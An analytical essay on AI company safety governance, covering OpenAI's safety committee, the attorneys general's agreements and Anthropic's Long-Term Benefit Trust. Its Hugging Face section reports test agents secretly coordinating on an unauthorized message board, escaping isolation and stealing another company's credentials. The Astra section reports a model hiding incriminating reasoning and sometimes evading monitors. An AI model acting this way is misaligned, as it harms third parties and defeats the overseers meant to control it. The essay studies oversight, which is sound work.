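
OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, soon after several senior safety researchers resigned. Six of its nine members came from management: Altman, who also sat on the board, and five senior technical employees. The other three were the directors Taylor, who chaired the committee, D'Angelo and the lawyer Nicole Seligman (OpenAI, 2024). Two former cybersecurity officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin, were available as outside advisers. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and could then only make recommendations.

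Paul Nakasone joined the committee in June and Zico Kolter in August. In September, after the review, the committee recommended that it become an independent oversight body that could delay a launch, Peters reported. Altman left the committee. Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members, according to The Decoder.

The September change is probably the best evidence that the appointees altered anything at OpenAI. When Nakasone, a retired general, and Kolter, a professor, joined the committee, it could only advise, and Altman, the chief executive, was a member. Within months, Altman had left the committee and it had the power to delay the company's products. But nobody has said publicly who proposed the change or whether Altman resisted it. OpenAI might have made the change even without Nakasone or Kolter, since it was under pressure from former employees and US senators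 had written to it about safety that summer.

OpenAI's plan to restructure soon made the committee's position uncertain. The original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024 and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. After they pressed OpenAI, it agreed in 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control.

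In September 2025, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, the attorneys general also wrote to the board that the company had to do better on safety (MLex, *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs*, 2025). The following month, they allowed the restructuring in return for a list of commitments.

### What the committee can stop

The committee can require OpenAI to take measures that reduce a risk, including halting a model's release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. A contract between the Foundation and the Group is supposed to contain that right. OpenAI had to give the contract to the attorney general but hasn't published it.

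It isn't clear how far the approval right extends. Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's 2026 contract with the Pentagon. It is also unclear whether the right covers models that OpenAI hasn't released. The agreement gives the committee oversight of "model development and deployment", and a measure to reduce risk could presumably include stopping a test or a training run. But the only drastic step the agreement names is halting a release, which wouldn't stop a model from causing damage during testing.

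OpenAI's leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. As chair, Kolter can also attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees, and he receives everything that the Group's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security. These rights are generous for someone without a vote, but they mostly entitle him to what managers have already decided to tell a board. The public terms don't give him test results automatically, or warnings that a junior manager didn't pass on.

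The Foundation could fix much of this. The Group has to give it, free of charge, the staff, research and models it reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The directors therefore have a way to get staff for the committee if it still has none of its own. Lopatto and Field report that Kolter said during the Musk trial that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, and a handful of part-time directors can't follow that many people's work without help.

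Taylor, who chairs both boards, seems to think of safety as the Group's job. In testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain, he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the Group was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the nonprofit's committee. The answer was still odd, because that committee can overrule the Group on safety.

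Kolter and Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, attend the Group's board as non-voting observers. The committee's other three members, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, have votes on that board. If the committee decides by majority, as board committees normally do, the two AI researchers can't halt a model unless one of the other three agrees. D'Angelo also has a commercial tie to OpenAI through Quora, whose chatbot service Poe is a major customer.

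Directors who vote on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each. The Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training together, so an employee of the company helps teach the directors how to oversee it.

### What the attorneys general added

Two elected officials with no seat at OpenAI may have done more for the committee than anyone the company appointed, but they do not appear to have given it its authority. The board did that on 15 September 2024, more than three weeks before Jennings opened her review. The California agreement says that the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt a release. Kolter likewise said in November 2025 that the agreements confirmed the committee's authority, according to UNB.

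| Feature | Board's decision, September 2024 | Agreements, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Halting a release | Could delay a launch | Confirmed, even for models within OpenAI's risk thresholds |
| Committee's home | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Must stay with the nonprofit |
| Chair | Kolter | Must have no vote on the Group's board |
| Information | Briefings before major releases | Chair also gets what the Group's directors get |
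| Safety decisions by the Group's directors | No Group board yet | Must consider only the mission |
| Changes to the committee's authority | Board could make them alone | OpenAI must notify California first |

The attorneys general protected powers that the board had already created and made them harder to remove. This was a large contribution because the board can undo one resolution with another, and because the committee's authority would have mattered much less if its parent nonprofit had lost control of the business. Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the result was a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal.

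Jennings and Bonta had leverage that no director had. OpenAI's investors had made billions of dollars conditional on the restructuring, and a legal challenge from either state could have delayed it for years. A director who objected could vote against the plan or resign. Nakasone, Kolter or Summers may have argued for the same protections inside the company, but there is no public record of it.

The agreements probably also helped to create Christiano's seat. OpenAI promised Delaware that within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, would not sit on the Group's board. Kolter was the only such director until Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. OpenAI could have met the requirement by taking an existing director off the Group's board, so the attorneys general were not responsible for its choice of a safety researcher.

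OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, requires the company to notify his office before materially changing the safety committee's authority, but it doesn't give him a veto. His office can meet members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year and senior people from the Group every quarter, but the agreement doesn't provide for regular meetings with the safety committee.

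CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) found that important questions about what would keep the Foundation independent were unanswered, and OpenAI didn't respond when asked for details. Weissman, a critic, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was illusory because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That was slightly overstated even then, since the nonprofit had dismissed the chief executive in 2023, though it couldn't make the dismissal last.

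Kolter's testimony about the committee's requests for delays is better evidence against Weissman. He testified on 12 May 2026, so neither of the two formal requests can be about the events of that summer and autumn, when OpenAI's safety decisions got much more public attention.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a severe test of the committee because the danger came from models OpenAI was still training and testing, long before anyone would have asked the directors to approve a release.

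The agents had been using an unauthorized message board inside OpenAI's systems since 12 May, according to Not For Private Gain's account. Around 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On 4 July they crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its tests of hacking ability on 7 July. About 700 agents later took part in the attack, stealing Hugging Face's internal credentials and copying some of its private code. OpenAI also acknowledged that the system it uses to monitor models' written reasoning wasn't running on those tests.

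Staff and managers made at least three decisions that an overseer might have questioned. They judged in June that the suspicious activity didn't require them to stop the test, restarted the tests three days after the crash, and ran the restarted tests without the monitors. A director wouldn't have needed academic expertise to notice the missing monitors. They could have asked for a list of the tests that ran without monitoring, and whoever wrote it would have had to explain the gap.

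OpenAI said publicly that the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident, which is the only documented part of the committee's role. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the directors had heard about the message board or the earlier escapes, what they asked for afterward, or whether they influenced the response. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks and tightened its security, but the company could have done this with or without pressure from the committee.

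METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research published their own investigation on 26 August. To its credit, OpenAI had asked METR for the audit, though it isn't clear whether the committee had a part in the request. The investigation examined how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Someone would need to study the company's emails and board papers with the same care to find out where the warnings stopped within the company.

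### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next big decision was about a release, so the committee's powers clearly applied. When the company slowed work on its Astra model in August, it told Axios that Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face attack. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

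Releasing Astra involved a trade-off. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model stayed within its authorized limits better than its predecessor did, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks it drew about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehavior. But it was also better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

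These findings are hard to interpret together because fewer flags might mean Astra behaves better, or partly that it leaves less for the monitors to find. OpenAI thought Astra was better aligned overall and found no sign that the model was hiding messages in ordinary text. A board would want a researcher like Kolter for this kind of judgment, although his best-known work is on how attackers get past a model's safeguards, not on how a model might evade its monitors.

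Directors also had unusually little written guidance. *Not For Private Gain* points out that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* didn't yet specify the safeguards that a model at the Critical level would need. OpenAI had promised in August to update the framework. Meanwhile, the company added stricter isolation, encryption of the model's saved copies and wider monitoring, but with no standard set in advance, someone had to decide whether these measures were enough.

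In its overview, OpenAI makes seven points about the model's safety but doesn't mention who approved the release. Under the 2024 arrangements, the committee should have received a briefing. It may have demanded some of those safeguards or accepted what managers proposed. Christiano had no part in the decision as a director because he joined six days later.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra delay

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on safety grounds. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* noted that the decision came as industry leaders were warning about the risks of more powerful AI. In its statement, OpenAI attributed the decision to concerns from its own researchers.

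If that account is complete, the committee wasn't needed. That would reflect well on OpenAI's staff without reflecting badly on the directors, since having to rely on the committee to stop every unsafe model would be a sign that the company's own checks were failing. The researchers may also have been more willing to object, and managers more willing to listen, because they knew the committee could halt the release anyway.

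By then Christiano was on the committee. When he joined, he wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously its other members and OpenAI's leaders took the risks. Neither he nor Kolter appears to have said publicly whether the committee discussed GPT-6.1 Astra before the company decided. A short note from OpenAI on what the committee recommended, and when, would reveal much more about its role than another description of its powers.

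### The letter from three dismissed researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. On 8 October the three published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to raise safety concerns or to work closely with outside experts.

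OpenAI, however, said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken the trust their work required, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The company described a pattern of misconduct but didn't disclose the details, and it didn't connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

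Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Wang said she had received access to an executive's email for recruiting, had asked the company to remove that access, and had reported accidentally opening a sensitive message within minutes of doing so. All three denied leaking a story about Astra to the press. Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has to protect secrets such as its security weaknesses, even from people with good intentions, but employees can't easily follow rules they don't know.

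The letter contains rare evidence of contact between directors and staff. Balesni had been working with other AI companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, and according to the letter, he did this "in coordination and discussion with board members" and senior executives. If so, at least some directors were talking to researchers about a specific danger without waiting for a formal briefing. The letter doesn't name the directors or say whether any of them sat on the committee. It also mentions rumors that the three had shared a board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

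That kind of contact between researchers and directors would make the committee less dependent on what managers choose to report, which is its main weakness. The contact would stop if researchers thought that talking to a director could get them fired. The committee therefore had a reason to care about the dismissals even if OpenAI had followed its own rules.

The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to avoid changes that would make models harder to monitor, and to write clear rules for working with other organizations. The committee, Kolter and Christiano don't seem to have replied publicly. They may have answered privately, or lawyers may have advised them not to discuss a personnel dispute, so their silence isn't good evidence that they ignored the letter.

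OpenAI partly did what the letter asked about evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The three researchers had feared that the dismissals would end OpenAI's work with METR, but they didn't. However, the program looked much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The researchers had warned of that too. Altman made his promise almost four weeks before they published the letter, so the program would probably have gone ahead in some form even if nobody on the committee had read it.

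## What Anthropic's trustees and directors have done, and how developers compare

Most of Anthropic's former government officials and academics sit on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which, unlike OpenAI's safety committee, can't halt a model's release. Trustees who think a release is too dangerous have to persuade managers or directors to stop it, or replace directors who won't listen. Their effect therefore depends a lot on how the trust works and on the directors it has chosen.

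### How the trust works

Anthropic said in 2023 that it created the trust because the general public, unlike customers and suppliers, can't bargain with an AI company over the harms it causes them. Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, even at a public benefit corporation, so Anthropic made the trust a shareholder. Its share, called Class T, earns no money but lets it elect directors. The trust must use that power to make the company balance profit against its public purpose.

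Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms, receive pay only for their time and elect their own successors. Short terms make it easy to drop a poor trustee, but a trustee who annoys the others can also lose the seat within a year.

Neil Buddy Shah is the only one of the five original trustees who remains. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Ben Bernanke had been a trustee for about four months and Christopher Stubbs for four weeks, so both had had little time to get to know the company before such a major change.

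Under the 2023 plan, the trust's right to elect directors would grow as time passed and Anthropic raised money, and would cover a majority of the board within four years. The trust now has the right to elect four of the seven directors. Reports differ on how many seats it "has", partly because some count the seats it may fill and others count the people in them. There have also been two vacancies, one among the five trustees and one among the four directors they elect. The breakdown by loops in October 2026 clears this up:

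| Seats | Elected before the listing by | Elected after the listing by | Directors in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The trust | The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan; one vacant |
| 2 | Holders of common shares | All voting shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| 1 | Investors with preferred shares | All voting shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% | Yasmin Razavi |

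Anthropic didn't say that the trust had chosen Liddell, but loops worked it out by elimination.

The founders' 50.1 percent comes from another special share, Class F, which Anthropic described in its October 2026 registration statement. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the share. It covers general shareholder votes, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. In 2023 Anthropic had created a seat for its newer investors to fill, so that the board would always hear their views, but the founders can now outvote those investors for that seat too.

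According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, when the founders disagree, a majority of them decides how to vote the founders' share. If there is no majority, its votes split in the same proportion as ordinary shareholders' votes, so ordinary shareholders in effect make the decision. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

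### Notice, vetoes and removal

Anthropic must notify the trust before taking certain steps that could greatly change the company. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares. Advance notice gives the trustees time to lobby the directors they elected, but notice alone doesn't stop the company from going ahead.

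Accounts differ on whether the trust can do more than that. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the registration statement explicitly denies trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can both be right if the trust's veto covers decisions such as mergers. Neither reports that trustees have a vote on releasing a model.

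Shareholders can also take the trust's powers away. The 2023 rules included what Anthropic called failsafe provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic argued that the trust was an experiment and might need fixing. That is reasonable, but shareholders could also use the provisions to remove trustees for doing their job.

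Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the new rules to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the co-founders get a third special share, Class E, which carries a vote only on limited matters. They lose it if they join a competitor (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

This resembles the staff revolt at OpenAI in 2023, except that Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote, so a similar fight might do less damage to the company. The trustees could still lose if they forced out a popular chief executive without enough staff support, however sound their reasons. Fried and Reiter see a shareholder override as a useful protection against reckless guardians, but it protects a reckless founder just as well if the employees are loyal.

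For three years the public couldn't check most of these terms. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique on a forum for the effective altruism movement, argued that Anthropic hadn't shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. In October 2026, loops was still asking for the trust agreement. Rijo reports that Anthropic published it on 26 October with its registration statement. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had to disclose far more about who controlled it, though the trustees may have pushed for publication in private.

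### A majority that lasted less than seven weeks

The trust took a long time to fill its seats. Jay Kreps, a software executive, joined the board in 2024, Hastings in 2025, and Liddell in February 2026. On 14 April the trust appointed Narasimhan, giving its appointees a majority, four of the seven seats, for the first time. Kreps resigned in May, so the majority lasted less than seven weeks. The trust still hadn't replaced him in early October.

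The trust wasn't late judged by the four-year limit, but it may have had the right to a majority well before it used that right. Some of the milestones for its extra seats depended on fundraising, and Anthropic has raised a total of $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz.

The vacancy matters because, loops reports, the chief executive broke ties on the board under the rules before the listing. If the three trust-elected directors wanted to delay a model and the two Amodeis and Razavi wanted to release it, a fourth trust-elected director who favored delay would carry the vote four to three. With the seat empty, the vote would be tied at three to three, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would decide.

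He couldn't have used that power on a vote where he had a conflict of interest, which presumably includes a vote on his own dismissal. There is no sign that the board ever split this way, and directors often disagree with the people who chose them. Anthropic may also have changed the rule when it listed. Still, the trust exists largely so that people other than the founders and investors choose a majority of the directors, and it gave up that majority for at least four months in 2026 by leaving a seat empty.

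Finding a good director is hard. Anthropic was months from a listing, and a candidate would have had to sort out any shares in competitors and accept a lot of scrutiny. A rushed choice might have been worse than a vacancy. But the same difficulty could slow the trust when it needs to act quickly. If directors refused to stop a dangerous release, the trustees could remove them but might then need months to find replacements, and developers now bring out new models much faster than that.

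### The directors the trust chose

Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have all run large companies or held senior jobs in them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive the other directors are supposed to oversee, is the only member of Anthropic's board who has made a career in AI research.

These are strange choices if the trust wanted directors who could judge a safety test without relying on management. They make more sense if it wanted people who aren't easily impressed by a founder. Hastings built Netflix, and his career doesn't depend on Anthropic's approval. He is also the lead independent director, a role that usually involves speaking for the outside directors when they disagree with management.

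According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan's background in the drug industry is relevant because drug companies have to give regulators evidence that a medicine is safe before selling it, and have to stop a trial if patients start getting hurt. This work is closer to risk management than to finance, which the research on banks suggests is an advantage. But Narasimhan also runs Novartis full-time.

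The committee's power is less clear than that of its OpenAI counterpart. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, looked for a rule on who decides whether Anthropic releases a powerful but dangerous model. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate for the company to defer to its board. The board oversees management, so it can always claim such decisions for itself, but someone has to bring the issue to the directors first. A written rule would make it much harder for managers to decide alone that a release was routine.

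KSL also reports that Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, the exchange that lists it, because the trust elects most of the board. Such companies don't need an independent committee to nominate directors, and Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on its nominating committee. The trust was meant to limit the founders' control over the board, but it has helped a founder take part in nominating directors. This may have little effect, since the trust has the final say on its four seats, but trustees with little time might rely on the committee's suggestions.

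### The Mythos report

The Financial Times, citing one unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's trustees had encouraged the company to release its Mythos model only to a limited group. This is the best public evidence that trustees have affected a safety decision.

If this is true, it is the kind of influence one would expect from a trust that has no vote on releases. Trustees advise the company's leaders, and good advice can change a decision without a vote. It would also support the idea that a seat's value lies mainly in persuasion.

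However, I wouldn't put much weight on this account. Its single unnamed source may have seen only part of the discussion, or may have wanted the trust to look useful while critics were calling it weak. It's also unclear whether managers had planned a wide release before the trustees "encouraged" a limited one. If the managers already wanted to be careful, the trustees were agreeing with them.

There seems to be no other public record of an objection, delay or disclosure that an Anthropic trustee or director caused. Kolter has testified about delays at OpenAI, but the companies may differ less than this suggests, because no Anthropic trustee has testified in court.

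Anthropic wrote in 2023 that trustees would stay out of ordinary commercial decisions and concentrate on extreme events, which gives a standard for judging the trust. For example, trustees could make sure that the company's leaders had incentives to check future models for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against attacks by foreign governments, even if that meant launching later than a competitor.

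Security against a foreign government is a very high standard, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have met it. The unsophisticated intruders whom Christiano described in November 2026 broke into both Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems. The trustees may have pressed for better security and been ignored, or the break-in might have been worse without them. But if the trust had made meeting this standard a condition of the chief executive's job, Anthropic's security would presumably have been better after three years.

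The trustees have one regular chance to speak in public. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with about two pages of commentary from the trust, and the company plans to publish a report every year. A closing statement in the company's own report is an awkward place for serious criticism. The commentary could become useful if trustees listed in it the advice they had given and what management did about it.

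### Are the trustees independent?

Critics' best example is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who in August 2026 went directly from overseeing Anthropic's leaders as a trustee to working for them as chief global affairs officer.

Cuéllar was a trustee when Liddell and Narasimhan joined the board, and he presumably had a say in both choices. Those two directors now make up the committee that oversees safety and risk at Anthropic, where he is an executive. Nobody has suggested that he chose them with a job in mind, and in February he may not have known that he would ever want one. He also gave up his seat on the trust.

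Other trustees might learn from this that the role can lead to a senior job at Anthropic. Anthropic stresses that trustees own no shares, which rules out the most obvious conflict of interest. But a trustee who hopes for such a job still has a lot to gain, and a reason to avoid being remembered as difficult. A waiting period of a year or two would remove much of that temptation, with little downside except for trustees who were considering a job there.

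Frazier told Stokel-Walker about a different worry, that Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. He thought this could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence, and called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Earlier trustees choose later ones, so the founders' influence should weaken with each round of appointments. It may not disappear, because trustees consult the company about new members and people tend to pick successors who think as they do.

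Mowshowitz has a different complaint, that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Anthropic's registration statement describes the trust as a group with expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The lawyers who helped design it also wrote, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), that it brought together experts in AI and ethics. Christiano, one of the first trustees, fitted that description. Since he left in 2024, the trust hasn't had a member known mainly for technical work on AI safety. Its current members come from global health, national security, economics and physics.

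Anthropic could reply that the trust's main job is to choose good directors and to step in if the company strays from its mission, which a trustee can do without being able to interpret model test results. Bernanke probably knows more than most AI researchers about when to trust confident executives in a crisis. This reply would be stronger if the trust had appointed a director with technical knowledge. Because it hasn't, the trustees would rely on the directors to spot a subtle danger, and the directors would rely on management.

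Independent trustees can still be influenced by the company's need for money. Anthropic had $895.4 billion in computing commitments in November, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Delaying an important model could therefore reduce both Anthropic's sales and its funding. A trustee with no shares wouldn't lose money personally, but might still hesitate to delay a model because Anthropic can't carry out its mission if it can't pay for computing.

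### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

Both companies have a body above the board that is supposed to protect a mission, but the two bodies have quite different strengths.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Body above the board | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
| Directors it elects | Four of seven | All of the OpenAI Group's directors |
| Its financial stake | None | 26% of the OpenAI Group |
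| Shared members | None; trustees don't sit on the board | Most Foundation directors also sit on the Group's board |
| Power over releases | Advice, and the choice of directors | Its safety committee can halt a release |
| AI researchers | None | Kolter and Christiano |

OpenAI's Foundation has more power over products than Anthropic's trustees do, and it has people who understand those products. Its weakness is that it gains financially when the business does well. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that because so many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Anthropic's trustees are further removed from their company's profits, but they have less ability to stop anything.

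Combining the two arrangements would give trustees with no financial stake control of a committee that includes safety researchers and can halt a release. Neither company has done this, though nothing obvious prevents it. Anthropic's trust could elect an AI safety researcher to the vacant board seat, and the board could then give its safety committee written authority to halt releases.

OpenAI's committee has asked for delays but isn't known to have halted a model against management's wishes, and Anthropic's trust isn't known to have removed a director. On paper, I think OpenAI's arrangement is more likely than Anthropic's to stop a particular dangerous release, because fewer steps have to go right. Anthropic's seems better suited to a slower problem, such as a chief executive who gradually stops caring about safety, if the trust fills its seats.

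### Do companies with these appointees score better?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades the main developers. The table lists the December 2025 grades alongside the former officials and academics who served at each company around that time.

| Developer | Former officials and academics | Grade, December 2025 |
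|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Richard Fontaine, on the trust | C+ |
| OpenAI | Paul Nakasone, Zico Kolter | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | John Hennessy, Roger Ferguson and Frances Arnold, on Alphabet's board | C |
| Meta | Robert Kimmitt, Dina Powell McCormick | D |
| xAI | None well known | D |

The number of former officials and academics doesn't seem to explain these grades. Alphabet had three and Meta had two, yet Meta scored no better than xAI. Anthropic, which had none on its board and one on its trust, tied for first place.

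The top two companies also both have a body above the board with a duty to a mission. The index covered eight developers, including three from China. If the grades had nothing to do with this feature, the two companies that have it would take the top two places only about 4 percent of the time. Luck therefore isn't the most likely explanation, although patterns like this are easy to find after seeing the results, and there will usually be one among eight companies.

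Selection is a bigger problem, because the trust and the good grade could both result from the founders' attitude to safety. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted to take more care over safety, and they were already planning an early version of the trust in 2021. They would probably have published safety policies and tested their models carefully with or without trustees.

The grades also partly measure company structure itself, because the index's governance and accountability section gives credit for a structure that puts safety ahead of profit. A company can therefore raise its score by creating a trust, even if the trust never changes a decision. A fairer test would drop that section and compare only what the companies did, such as how long they tested a model before release or how quickly they disclosed an accident. Even then, a safety panel mostly grades what companies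 publish, so it may reward a company for writing good reports.

Following one company over time avoids some of these problems, but it is also hard, as OpenAI's grades show. They rose from D+ in December 2024 to C in July 2025 and C+ in December 2025. During that year, OpenAI appointed no former official or academic to its board, and it lost Lawrence Summers. Nakasone and Kolter had joined before the first grade, and their work might have taken time to have an effect. But the index also changed its questions between editions, and two attorneys general were pressing OpenAI to protect its safety committee.

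The effect of appointments will be no easier to judge at Anthropic. Liddell, Bernanke and Stubbs all arrived after the December 2025 grades, but in the year they joined, the company also fought with the White House, raised a record sum from the public and gave its founders a majority of the general vote. The appointments or any of these other events could explain a change in its next grade.
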